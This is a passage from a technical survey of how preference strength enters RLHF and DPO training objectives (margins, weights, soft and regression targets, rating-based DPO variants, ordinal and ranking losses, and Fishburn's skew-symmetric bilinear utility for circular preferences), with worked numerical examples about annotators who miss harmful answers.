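The two comparisons can come from different prompts, so they provide a way to weigh an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another, which Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem shows ordinary comparisons lack. This approach comes from MACBETH, a decision analysis method that builds a numerical scale from qualitative judgments about differences.

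If an annotator says only that fixing a drug dose matters more than fixing a spelling mistake, it could matter twice as much or 500 times as much. A series of comparisons can narrow this down. Suppose the step from response A to response B and the step from B to C each matter exactly as much as a spelling mistake. The step from A to C is then worth two spelling mistakes, and the annotator can use it to find a step worth four. After nine doublings, the step is worth 512. *ResponseRank* cites a 1955 result by Suppes and Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, comparisons of this kind determine a person's utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. The difficulty is finding enough responses of intermediate severity, which may not exist between a typo and a death.

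Chittepu and colleagues argue that people find relative judgments easier than ratings, and cite studies in which annotators were more reliable when they picked the best and worst items from a set than when they scored each one. Their own experiments used labels from language models instead of human annotators. They derived some labels from scores the models had given, and got the rest by asking GPT-4.1-mini which of two preferences was stronger. It is therefore still unknown how reliably people can tell whether a factual error in a history answer matters more than a bug in code.

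### Response times and agreement

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so a developer may be able to learn something about strength without asking, by recording how long each choice takes. But people also differ in speed. Suppose one annotator takes 5 seconds over a strong preference and 10 over a weak one, while a slower colleague takes 20 and 40. If the developer compares these times directly, the first annotator's weak preference looks stronger than the colleague's strong one.

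*ResponseRank* therefore ranks response times only within groups where they are roughly comparable, such as the choices of one annotator or choices between texts of similar length. It uses only the order of the times, so it has to assume that faster choices within a group reflect stronger preferences, but not how much stronger. In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, the method did only slightly better than an ordinary reward model when all annotators were put in a single group. Because the method ranks times only within groups, the ranking can't be used to tell whether one annotator's strongest preference is stronger than another's.

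On real data from MultiPref, response times did not help even with this precaution. The annotators also had to grade the strength of each preference and justify their choice, which probably obscured how long they took to decide. Using their labels of "clear" or "slight" preference improved a reward model's score on an outside benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators improved it by 3.0 points.

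Neither agreement nor response time is a reliable guide to harm. High agreement may mean only that the better answer is obvious. An annotator may also take a long time to reject an answer because they looked up a drug dose and found it dangerous, and the method would count this slow response as a weak preference.

### The case for counting every preference alike

The argument for ignoring preference strength is reasonable and has several parts. The remedies researchers propose address some parts better than others.

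Different groups of annotators use the same labels differently. In HelpSteer3, the annotators for general, scientific and coding tasks gave many judgments of "better", while those for multilingual tasks gave more "slightly better" ones and their overall labels clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies that supplied the annotators may have trained them differently, and that the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. The labels alone don't show whether the multilingual annotators had weaker preferences or were more cautious in labeling them.

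The usual fix is to rescale each person's answers. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. This removes differences in people's habits of naming large or small amounts, but also real differences in what they judged. Suppose one labeler judges questions of style and names amounts of $1, $2 and $3, and another judges medical questions and names $100, $200 and $300. After rescaling, both have amounts of 1, 2 and 3, so a dangerous medical error counts no more than an awkward paragraph. A developer can avoid this problem by assigning questions to labelers at random.

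A deeper objection is that preference strengths may not be comparable between people, because each person's utility scale has its own arbitrary unit. A person's choices, even among gambles, show how strong their preferences are relative to each other, but not relative to anyone else's. Any rule for rescaling people's utilities to a common unit therefore rests on an assumption about how their preferences compare.

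In the college admissions example, 80 percent of users each lose 1 unit when a chatbot mentions the Pell Grant and 20 percent each gain 50. Suppose a developer rescales so that every person's largest difference equals 1. If each person has judged only this pair, every loss and every gain becomes 1, and mentioning the grant scores $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. This is the win-minus-loss difference, which doesn't reflect preference strength. Now suppose everyone has also compared good and poor feedback on an essay, which matters 10 units to each of them. The loss for each of the richer 80 percent becomes 0.1, the gain for each of the poorer 20 percent stays at 1, and mentioning the grant scores $0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.12$. Rescaling can therefore recover strength relative to the other things a person cares about, provided the person has judged several of them. It still treats everyone's greatest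 concern as equally great, which is an ethical choice rather than a measurement.

People also have a reason to exaggerate when they report strengths. Suppose six people prefer answer A by 3 points each, four prefer answer B by 5 points each, and the highest possible report is 10. Honest reports favor B by 20 to 18. If only the first group exaggerates and reports 10 each, A wins by 60 to 20, because people who report honestly lose influence to those who exaggerate. If both groups report 10, A wins by 60 to 40, the same result as a majority vote. The developer has then done extra work to collect strengths but learned only which answer each person prefers.

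A fixed budget helps limit exaggeration. If each person has 100 points to spread over many comparisons, giving more to one leaves less for the others. Whitfill and Slocum suggest further study of willingness to pay under a fixed budget. But people can still shift points from comparisons they expect to win anyway to close ones. A budget also gives the same total weight to someone with many grave concerns as to someone with a few trivial ones. Asking people which of two preferences is stronger prevents them from naming a huge number, though a determined annotator could still rank a favorite cause above everything else.

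How much exaggeration matters depends on who is answering. Paid annotators have little to gain from steering a model, but users who rate a deployed chatbot, or organized groups of them, might gain a lot. People can also manipulate ordinary comparisons. When there are several responses, someone who wants A to have the highest Borda score can lower B's score by falsely claiming to prefer a weaker response C to B.

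The last part of the argument is that one comparison per person gives everyone an equal voice, as one vote does. This is morally appealing when people disagree about values or taste, and it prevents people from gaining influence by expressing their preferences more forcefully. But a developer could also give everyone an equal voice by asking each person for two comparisons, which reveal far more than one in the settings that Halpern and colleagues review.

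Even if we knew exactly how strong people's preferences were, we would still have to choose how to combine them. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response that gives everyone 2 units of utility and another that gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. Adding utilities ranks the two equally, since both average 2. Multiplying them, a rule called Nash welfare, favors the first, because for one person from each half, $2 \times 2$ is more than $3 \times 1$.

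Whitfill and Slocum avoid much of this debate by taking the developer's own preferences as the target. They treat labelers as instruments for measuring those preferences rather than as voters, so correcting a labeler who consistently overstates preference strength is not unfair to anyone. This is convincing when labelers are judging whether a drug dose is correct, but less convincing when they disagree about how a chatbot should discuss religion, because someone then has to decide whose preferences the developer should adopt.

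### When nobody notices the harm

A label may not reflect a serious harm because the annotator sees the harm but has no way to express how bad it is, as when a lethal dose and a badly written answer both fall under "much worse". A richer scale solves that problem, but it doesn't help with the other possible reason, which is that the annotator doesn't see the harm at all.

Suppose five annotators compare two medical answers, one of which is more clearly written but recommends a dangerous dose. Four don't notice the dose and prefer the dangerous answer by 1 unit. The fifth notices it and prefers the safe answer by 100 units. Which answer wins depends on how the developer collects and combines their judgments.

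| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Dangerous answer wins, 4 to 1 |
| Average on a scale from −3 to 3 | Dangerous answer ahead by 0.2 |
| The three most similar labels | Dangerous answer "slightly better", with perfect agreement |
| Average of unlimited amounts | Safe answer ahead by 19.2 |

Only the unlimited scale lets the one annotator who saw the harm outweigh the other four. The outlier filter deletes that annotator's judgment. But the unlimited scale could also let one mistaken or dishonest annotator override four who were right. If all five miss the dangerous dose, every method in the table favors the dangerous answer.

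A richer scale can even make an unseen harm more damaging. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) notes that graded labels, unlike binary ones, can be wrong by varying degrees. If an annotator rates a confident, false answer "much better" than a cautious, true one, a label of 3 does more damage than a binary vote would. Zhang and colleagues observe that errors can be hard to detect and that people disagree about how serious they are. Hallucinations and other errors played a part in 14 percent of the disagreements they sampled from MultiPref and 24 percent of those from HelpSteer2.

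Annotators need more knowledge or better ways to check responses to detect harm that would otherwise go unseen. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues required relevant degrees for scientific questions and software engineering experience for code, and they encouraged annotators to check facts online. But they also filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so the high agreement in that dataset is weak evidence of how well people judge severe harm.

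### When the harm falls on someone else

Willingness to pay is hardest to interpret when the labeler would not suffer the harm. A labeler can say what a clearer recipe is worth because they can imagine cooking from it, but they lose nothing by receiving usable instructions for a weapon. The amount they would pay to get a refusal instead depends on how much they care about strangers and how much money they have, neither of which measures what the victims would lose. The amount also need not grow with the number of victims. A labeler who would pay $20 to avoid an answer that endangers one person will not necessarily pay $20,000 to avoid one that endangers a thousand.

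Taking the developer's preferences as the target helps a little. A developer who cares about strangers could ask labelers how much the developer should be willing to pay to prevent the harm. But the labelers would be guessing at the developer's values. Whitfill and Slocum prove that enough payment data identifies the best model, but their proof requires the amounts to equal the developer's own utility differences, and the labelers' guesses may not.

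Asking the potential victims instead brings back the problem of wealth. The students who most need to hear about the Pell Grant could offer the least for the information. Rescaling each person's amounts would correct for this only if wealth changed all of that person's answers by the same factor. A developer could instead ask annotators to describe the harm, including how many people it would affect and whether those people could recover, which is roughly what severity labels do. Annotators then do not have to price other people's injuries, but the developer still has to decide how much each kind of harm should count.

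## How do training objectives use margins and ratings?

Some training objectives require a larger reward difference, or margin, for a stronger preference. Others give stronger preferences more weight, or train the model toward a specific reward difference (a regression target). The choice matters most when preferences conflict. One strong preference can outweigh two slight ones with a weight or a regression target, but not with a margin of any size if the preferences directly conflict.

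### One notation for all the losses

Every loss below depends on $\Delta$, the reward of the chosen response $y_w$ minus the reward of the rejected response $y_l$. With a separate reward model, $\Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$. In DPO, $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' scaled log-ratios, $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The ordinary loss is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ in both cases. A labeler reports a preference strength $s$, such as 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better".

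The running example has two pairs, one with $s = 1$ and one with $s = 3$, and the model starts with $\Delta = 0$ for both. The push on a pair is the rate at which its loss falls as $\Delta$ rises (the negative derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$). For the ordinary loss, the push is $\sigma(-\Delta)$, so it starts at 0.5 for both pairs. It shrinks as $\Delta$ grows but never reaches zero. If all the labels for a pair agree, no finite $\Delta$ minimizes the loss, and training stops only because of regularization, conflicts with other pairs or a limit on the number of steps.

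### Margins inside the logistic function

For the reward model behind its Llama 2 chatbots, Meta subtracted a margin $m(s)$ from the reward difference:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\Delta - m(s)\big).$$

*Llama 2* (2023) describes four strength labels, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for these labels, and also a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If ratings are available instead of labels, the margin can be the rating gap. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the chosen response is rated 5 and the rejected one 2, so the margin is 3. The reward model in *UltraFeedback* (2023) also uses the rating gap.

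The push is now $\sigma(m - \Delta)$. With margins of 1 for the slight pair and 3 for the strong pair, the pushes are 0.73 and 0.95 when $\Delta = 0$. Training continues to increase $\Delta$ after it reaches the margin, since the push there is still 0.5, the same as a pair without a margin gets at $\Delta = 0$. The margin is therefore a soft minimum, and the loss does not penalize a slight pair for ending up with a difference of 10.

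Margins also spread out the rewards. Meta found that its reward model's scores split into a high group and a low group, especially with larger margins, and cautioned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models because the improvement diminished as the data grew. This may be because a reward model trained on more comparisons can learn more about preference strength by pooling similar pairs.

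Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, applied the same idea to DPO. Their method, ODPO, sets the margin to

$$m = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(y_w) - \text{score}(y_l)\big),$$

where $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ controls the size of the margin. The scores can come from people or from a program such as a toxicity classifier. With $\alpha = 0$, the method is ordinary DPO.

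A model of noisy judgment justifies the loss. In this model, a judge perceives each response's reward plus an independent random error from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such errors follows the logistic distribution, so if the chosen response's reward is higher by $\Delta$, the perceived difference exceeds the margin $m$ with probability $\sigma(\Delta - m)$. For $m = 0$ this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Minimizing the loss therefore maximizes the probability that the chosen response wins by more than the margin.

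Khorasani and colleagues point out that the probability that a perceived difference exceeds a margin is different from the probability that a labeler would pick a particular strength label. For example, a labeler who perceived a difference of 10 would be unlikely to choose "slightly better", even though 10 exceeds a margin of 1.

In DPO, margins of this size also correspond to very large changes in the policy. With $\lambda = 0.1$, raising $\Delta$ to 1 multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Raising it to 3 multiplies them by $e^{30}$, or about 10 trillion. IPO's target multiplies them by only $e^5$, or about 148.

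### Margins when some prompts are harder to judge

Labelers are less consistent on some prompts than on others. Khorasani and colleagues represent this with a scale $q(x)$ for each prompt and compare two places to put it:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{q(x)} - m\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta - m}{q(x)}\right).$$

If $m = 3$ and $q = 2$, the first loss raises the soft minimum from 3 to 6, while the second keeps it at 3 and changes more gradually around it. The first loss makes sense if "much better" means a difference that is large compared with the noise, and the second makes sense if it means a fixed amount of reward.

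One comparison cannot determine $q$, because a different value of $q$ would fit equally well with a different reward difference. Several comparisons on the same prompt are sometimes enough. Suppose the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for A over C, and we know the value inside $\sigma$ in the second loss for each comparison. If we add the first two values and subtract the third, the unknown rewards cancel and $1/q$ remains. If the third margin were 2, the result would be 0 for any $q$, so $q$ would stay unknown. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in general, determining $q$ requires margins that are not all differences between fixed numbers assigned to the responses.

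Most prompts in their data have only one pair, so they train a single network to predict $q$ from prompt features and keep its output between 1/2 and 2. They estimate the reward differences for this step with five auxiliary models, each of which scores only prompts it was not trained on. The fitted scale may therefore reflect those models' errors as well as inconsistent labels.

### Taking the margin from a weaker preference

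The method of Chittepu and colleagues, DPO-PoP, uses their labels for which of two preferences is stronger. The reward difference of the weaker one becomes the margin for the stronger:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{strong}} - \text{clip}(\Delta'_{\text{weak}})\big).$$

Here $\Delta'_{\text{weak}}$ comes from a copy of the policy that changes slowly during training, and the clip function keeps the margin between 0 and a chosen maximum. Without these two measures, the margins can grow without limit and the loss can explode. Training also treats the margin as a constant. Otherwise it could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference, which would lower the margin.

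In the running example the margin starts at zero, so the strong pair gets a push of 0.5. The slight pair gets none, because it only supplies the margin. The slight pair's $\Delta$ rises only if the data contain another comparison in which it is the stronger preference. If training on that comparison raises its $\Delta$ to 1, the push on a strong pair whose $\Delta$ is still zero rises to 0.73.

How developers match preferences therefore affects how much training each one gets. Chittepu and colleagues tried comparing every preference with two weaker ones, which represents all preferences about equally. They also tried matching preferences at random. Strong preferences are then more often the stronger of the two, so they receive more training.

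### Weights outside the logistic function

Wang and colleagues put the strength in front of the ordinary loss instead. They call the result scaled Bradley–Terry:

$$-s \log \sigma(\Delta).$$

Multiplying the loss on a "much better" pair by three has the same effect as including that pair three times in the data. The initial gradient is 0.5 for a pair with a weight of one and 1.5 for the "much better" pair. The loss doesn't require a minimum difference between the scores of the two responses.

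Wang and colleagues argue that weighting the loss works better than adding a margin when the model already ranks a pair correctly. If $s = 3$ and $\Delta = 1$, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94, and they worry that such a high loss could lead the model away from correct predictions. But training depends on the gradient of the loss rather than its value, and the two gradients are similar in size (0.88 and 0.81) and both increase $\Delta$. The methods differ much more when the model is badly wrong. At $\Delta = -3$, the size of the gradient is almost 1 with the margin and 2.86 with the weight.

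They also expect weights to be more robust to labeling errors, since people make more mistakes about slight preferences than strong ones. This is plausible for careless errors, but a weight also triples the effect of a confident mistake.

Weighting a single pair's loss does not change the $\Delta$ that minimizes it. Suppose 80 percent of judgments favor one response and 20 percent favor the other, all with the same strength label. The weighted loss is smallest at $\Delta = \log 4 \approx 1.39$, whether the label is 1 or 3. The margin loss is smallest at 2.15 if the label is 1 and at 4.10 if it is 3. If a model could fit every pair separately, these weights would make no difference to the final result. They matter when improving the fit to one pair worsens the fit to another.

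### Soft targets and regression targets

An ordinary preference label in effect sets the target probability of a win to 1. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, replace the 1 with a soft target $p = \sigma(\gamma s)$, where $\gamma$ controls how quickly the target approaches 1 as strength increases. The loss is

$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta),$$

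and it is smallest at $\Delta = \gamma s$. A very large $\gamma$ brings back the ordinary loss, and with $\gamma = 0$ every target is one half. This reverses the Bradley–Terry argument for recovering strength from choices: the developer starts with a strength and calculates how often people would choose the response.

Some developers assign the probabilities by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* gives an example with targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four strength labels. The corresponding reward differences are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so the difference for the strongest label is less than five times the difference for the weakest.

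Whitfill and Slocum use regression in their method, cardinal DPO. If a labeler would pay $w$ to get the better response, the loss is

$$(\Delta - w)^2.$$

The push is $2(w - \Delta)$, so it is proportional to the remaining distance from the target $w$ and turns negative if $\Delta$ exceeds $w$. IPO is the same kind of regression, with a target of 1/2 for every pair in this notation. Cardinal DPO replaces that fixed target with the labeler's payment.

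The table compares the losses for the running example, with $m = w = s$ and $\gamma = 1$.

| Loss | Initial push, slight pair | Initial push, strong pair | Best difference, slight and strong pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.50 | Infinite for both |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.95 | Infinite for both, with a soft minimum of 1 and 3 |
| Weight | 0.50 | 1.50 | Infinite for both |
| Soft target | 0.23 | 0.45 | 1 and 3 |
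| Regression | 2.00 | 6.00 | 1 and 3 |

Changing the learning rate rescales a whole row, so the ratio within a row is more informative than the individual numbers. A weight or a regression target pushes the strong pair three times as hard as the slight pair, but a margin pushes it only 1.3 times as hard.

### When preferences conflict

Suppose a change to the model raises $\Delta$ by $t$ for one strong pair and lowers it by $t$ for each of two slight pairs. This resembles Whitfill and Slocum's example, in which fixing one medical error competes with two small improvements. The strong pair has strength 3 and each slight pair has strength 1, so a method that maximizes average utility should make $t$ positive.

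The second column of the table shows the value at which $t$ settles. The third column shows the reward for mentioning the grant minus the reward for leaving it out, using the same utilities as in the earlier college admissions example and assuming that users report their utilities honestly.

| Loss | One strong pair against two slight pairs | Mentioning the Pell Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.69 | −1.39 |
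| Margin | −1.03 | −2.10 |
| Soft target | −0.01 | −0.34 |
| Weight | +0.41 | +2.53 |
| Regression | +0.33 | +9.20 |

The margin loss favors the wrong side in both cases. A margin can raise the push on a pair only to just under 1, and every slight pair starts with a push of at least 0.5, so two slight pairs always outweigh one strong pair in a conflict like this. The margin loss favors the wrong side by more than the ordinary loss does because margins also raise the push on the slight pairs.

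The weighted loss gives the logarithm of the ratio of total strength on one side to total strength on the other, which is $\log(3/2)$ in the first example, so it always favors the side with more total strength. Regression gives the average itself, so it recovers the 9.2 units by which mentioning the grant raises average utility. Soft targets fall in between because the logistic function flattens large strengths, so a gain of 50 counts for little more than a gain of 5. A smaller $\gamma$ reduces the flattening. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the result in the first example is +0.10.

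Conflicts in a real network are rarely this direct. A model may be able to improve a medical answer without spoiling two others, and a margin then maintains the push on the medical pair after the pushes on the pairs with slight preferences have faded. The limit on the push prevents one mistaken "much better" label from outweighing two correct labels, but it also prevents one labeler who spots a lethal dose from outweighing two who miss it.

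### Ratings as extra reward

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, combine comparisons with ratings of each response. Their first method, RDPO, adds the rating $\hat r$ to the reward that the comparisons imply:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y) + \frac{\lambda}{\lambda_1}\,\hat r(x,y)\Big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A smaller $\lambda_1$ expresses more trust in the ratings. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\lambda + \hat r/\lambda_1}$ and rescales. Solving for $r$ and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry loss, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

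$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\Delta - \frac{\lambda}{\lambda_1}\, g\right),$$

where $g$ is the rating gap, the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's.

This is a margin loss with $m = \lambda g/\lambda_1$, but the reasoning is different. The policy first follows the ratings, and the comparisons then adjust it. If the ratings equal the true rewards and $\lambda_1 = \lambda$, the policy in effect counts each reward twice. Setting both $\lambda$ and $\lambda_1$ to 0.1, for example, is the same as using the true reward alone with a KL penalty of 0.05.

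A variant, RIPO, applies the same change to IPO:

$$\left(\Delta - \frac{\lambda}{\lambda_1}\, g - \frac12\right)^2.$$

The target is now 1/2 plus the scaled rating gap, so training stops at a finite difference that depends on the ratings.

### Ratings as a second likelihood

The third method, ML-RDPO, treats a rating gap as a noisy measurement of the true reward difference. It assumes that the errors follow a bell curve with variance $V$ and that, for a given prompt and pair of responses, they are independent of which response the labeler chose. The probability of seeing both the choice and the rating gap is then a product, and its negative logarithm is, up to a constant,

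$$-\log \sigma(\Delta) + \frac{(g - \Delta)^2}{2V}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is a regression on the rating gap. A developer can omit the second term for pairs without ratings, whereas RDPO needs a rating gap for every pair.

The variance $V$ determines whether the ordinary loss or the rating term dominates. With $V = 0.01$, the value Viano and colleagues used in their main experiments, rating gaps of 1 and 3 lead to reward differences of almost exactly 1 and 3. With $V = 1$, the differences are 1.23 and 3.05. With $V = 100$, they are about 3.6 and 4.3, because the ordinary loss keeps increasing both differences and the rating term barely limits them.

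Viano and colleagues motivate their work by pointing out that comparisons don't distinguish two excellent responses, which the model should imitate, from two terrible ones, which it should avoid. Their losses don't distinguish these cases either, because they use only the gap between the ratings. Two answers rated 5 and 4 contribute exactly as much as two rated 2 and 1, even if both of the second pair are dangerous. Viano and colleagues leave methods that use the individual ratings for future work.

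### When ratings are wrong

Suppose a chosen response deserves a rating 3 points higher than the rejected one, but someone has swapped the two ratings, so that $g = -3$. With $\lambda = \lambda_1 = 0.1$, the RDPO margin is −3 and the initial push is 0.05. Lowering $\lambda_1$ to 1/40 changes the margin to −12 and reduces the initial push to about 0.000006. The preference label is still correct, but it has almost no effect until the model strongly prefers the wrong response.

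Viano and colleagues tested this by swapping the ratings in 10 or 30 percent of the training pairs. Win rates fell quickly with $\lambda_1 = 1/40$ but hardly changed with $\lambda_1 = 1/10$.

They also proved that a suitable $\lambda_1$ protects RDPO in general. With high probability, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most a quantity of order

$$\sqrt{C \cdot \min\{E_{\text{comp}},\, E_{\text{rat}}\}}.$$

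$E_{\text{rat}}$ is the mean squared error of the rating gaps, $E_{\text{comp}}$ is the corresponding error from learning with comparisons alone, and $C$ measures how poorly the training data cover the responses a policy might give. RDPO's guarantee is therefore as good as that of the better source. Accurate ratings can help a great deal, because $E_{\text{comp}}$ grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. It grows this way because, as discussed earlier, near-unanimous choices give little information about preference strength.

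The guarantee requires $\lambda_1 = \lambda E_{\text{rat}}/E_{\text{comp}}$, but a developer usually knows neither error. Viano and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda_1$ on one model and used the best one for two others. Because $E_{\text{rat}}$ is an average, rare mistakes about severe harm hardly affect it. If one pair in 10,000 contains a lethal answer and its rating gap is wrong by 4 points, this adds only 0.0016 to $E_{\text{rat}}$. The recommended $\lambda_1$ would barely change, and training would give the mistaken rating the same weight as every other rating.

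### Strength labels as ordered categories

*Beyond Binary Preferences* criticizes margins, weights and soft labels because developers choose the numbers by hand, without a model of how people assign strength labels. It proposes ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The reward model learns thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$ along with the rewards, and a label corresponds to the range between two thresholds. The probability of "slightly better" is

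$$\sigma(\zeta_2 - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_1 - \Delta),$$

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. A "slightly better" label covers reward differences between 0.5 and 1.5, and its loss is smallest in the middle, at $\Delta = 1$. A "much better" label covers everything above 3, so its probability is $\sigma(\Delta - 3)$. Its loss is the margin loss with a margin of 3, except that the model learns the margin from data. At $\Delta = 0$, the gradient magnitude is 0.44 for the "slightly better" pair and 0.95 for the "much better" pair. Unlike a margin loss, this method penalizes large reward differences on "slightly better" pairs.

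Learned thresholds can correct for some labeling habits. Shifting every label by one level barely changed the reward model's accuracy, because the thresholds shifted too. But the method uses one set of thresholds for all labelers, so it still assumes that they all mean the same thing by each label. It also has no upper threshold for the strongest label, and it cannot distinguish a bad answer from a lethal one if the alternative to each was rated "much better".

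The thresholds also need regularization. If the model puts every training example in the right range, doubling all the rewards and thresholds lowers the loss further, so there is no finite best solution. The researchers therefore penalize the squares of the thresholds. This penalty helps set the scale of the rewards, so a learned threshold of 3 has no meaning outside the model.

### Rankings of comparisons

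*ResponseRank* uses only the order of preference strengths within a group of comparisons. Suppose the group contains the two pairs from the running example, with the strong pair ranked first. The method adds an imaginary third item with a fixed score of 0 and ranks it last. It then uses the Plackett–Luce model, which fills a ranking from the top and picks each next item with probability proportional to $e$ raised to its score. The probability of the correct ranking is

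$$\frac{e^{\Delta_{\text{strong}}}}{e^{\Delta_{\text{strong}}} + e^{\Delta_{\text{slight}}} + 1} \cdot \frac{e^{\Delta_{\text{slight}}}}{e^{\Delta_{\text{slight}}} + 1},$$

and the loss is minus its logarithm.

The initial push is 0.67 for the strong pair and 0.17 for the slight pair. Both differences stay positive because each pair has to rank above the imaginary item, whose value is 0. Training increases both differences without limit while keeping the strong pair's larger, so the ranking does not determine how much stronger one preference is than the other. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula becomes $\sigma(\Delta)$, the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. A developer can therefore include comparisons that have no strength signal by putting each in its own group.

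### New and recycled strength information

Including preference strength in a formula may not add any new information, because some methods take the number from a reward model that itself learned from plain comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum make this objection to ODPO and to REBEL, a method from Gao and colleagues. REBEL uses the same regression as cardinal DPO, but its target is a reward model's score rather than a labeler's stated payment.

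The objection does not apply to every use of ODPO. In one experiment, Amini and colleagues calculated margins from people's quality ratings of summaries, which are new information. In another, a sentiment classifier scored movie reviews and also determined which review counted as better, so its scores restored information that the binary labels had left out.

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) describes margins that depend on the reward model's own confidence, as an alternative to expensive human annotation. If that confidence comes only from plain comparisons, the margins add no information about preference strength. For example, the two developers in Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility proof would get the same reward model, and therefore the same margins and final policy, which is wrong for one of them.

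Recycled margins can still be useful. A regularized reward model pools similar pairs, and using its reward differences as finite targets in DPO may keep the policy from overfitting to single labels. But flaws in the reward model carry over too. In the earlier examples, an obvious spelling mistake loses 99.9 percent of comparisons, while a fifth of judges miss a lethal error. A reward model that fits these choices gives a difference of 6.9 for the spelling mistake and 1.4 for the lethal error. If these differences were used as margins, the policy would have to meet a target about five times as large for the spelling mistake as for the lethal error.

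Several methods fall between collecting new human labels and reusing existing scores. DPO-PoP calculates the size of each margin from the policy, but a person can judge which preference is stronger. Khorasani and colleagues combine human labels of preference strength with a prompt scale fitted to their auxiliary models. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues use Reddit readers' votes, which measure an answer's popularity.

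Ratings from another language model also add new information, but about that model's judgment. The UltraFeedback dataset, which Kim and colleagues and Viano and colleagues both use, contains ratings by GPT-4. A smaller model can learn from the rating gaps how much better GPT-4 considered one answer than another. If GPT-4 overlooked a dangerous dose, the ratings will not reflect the danger, and a method that gives them more weight will reinforce the mistake more strongly.

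## Can strength be kept when preferences are circular?

A training objective can keep preference strength when preferences are circular if it assigns a strength to each pair of responses instead of a score to each response. Decision theorists worked out the mathematics for this in the 1980s. But the resulting policy can still produce a harmful response. Also, most existing methods that score pairs measure how certain a preference is rather than how strong it is.

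Preferences form a cycle if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Developers often choose win rates because of this possibility. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies Nash learning to diffusion models, gives the usual reason: Bradley–Terry and similar models derive every preference from a difference in reward, so they cannot represent a cycle. Most ways of restoring strength share this limitation. Ratings give each response one number, and so do the rewards that DPO learns, with or without a margin. The differences between three such numbers always cancel around a cycle:

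$$\big(u(A)-u(B)\big) + \big(u(B)-u(C)\big) + \big(u(C)-u(A)\big) = 0.$$

### A strength for every pair

In 1982, Peter Fishburn proposed skew-symmetric bilinear utility, which Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, use to study voting. It assigns a signed strength $\phi(x,y)$ to each pair of outcomes, positive if the person prefers $x$. "Skew-symmetric" means that $\phi(x,y) = -\phi(y,x)$, so if $x$ is better than $y$ by 10, $y$ is worse than $x$ by 10. "Bilinear" means that the strength between two lotteries $p$ and $q$, which give each outcome with some probability, is an average:

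$$\phi(p,q) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,\phi(x,y).$$

The person prefers $p$ if this number is positive. A policy is a lottery over responses, so the same formula compares policies.

Expected utility is the special case $\phi(x,y) = u(x) - u(y)$. Fishburn's theory drops two of expected utility's assumptions, transitivity and independence. The values of $\phi$ are unique except for the choice of unit, so it makes sense to call one preference ten times as strong as another.

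Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden also published in 1982, offers a psychological interpretation of the strength $\phi(x,y)$. People who choose one option anticipate regret if the other would have turned out better, and relief if it would have turned out worse. The strength includes these feelings, so it depends on what the person gave up as well as what they got. According to Brandl and Brandt, the two theories coincide when the outcomes of the two lotteries are independent. This interpretation fits a labeler, who sees both responses, better than a chatbot user, who usually sees one and never learns what the other would have been.

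A common objection to circular preferences is that others can exploit the person who holds them. Someone who has A would pay to exchange it for C, then pay to exchange C for B and B for A, and end up with A again and less money. Brandl and Brandt reply that this depends on the person being offered one exchange at a time. A person who can choose any lottery over A, B and C can pick the best one and refuse every further exchange. A language model already draws its responses at random, so it can use such a lottery.

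### The strength game

The strength game is the game from Nash learning with $\phi(p,q)$ as the payoff. The win-rate game is the special case where $\phi$ is the win-minus-loss difference. In both games, the minimax theorem guarantees that some policy does at least as well as any opponent it faces.

Suppose A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and C beats A by 10 because A is seriously harmful. If judges always choose the better response, the win-rate game counts all three wins equally, so it becomes rock-paper-scissors and its solution gives each response probability 1/3. The strength game's solution gives A 1/12, B 10/12 and C 1/12. As a check, the table shows how each response scores against that mixture.

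| Response | Against A (1/12) | Against B (10/12) | Against C (1/12) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +10/12 | −10/12 | 0 |
| B | −1/12 | 0 | +1/12 | 0 |
| C | +10/12 | −10/12 | 0 | 0 |

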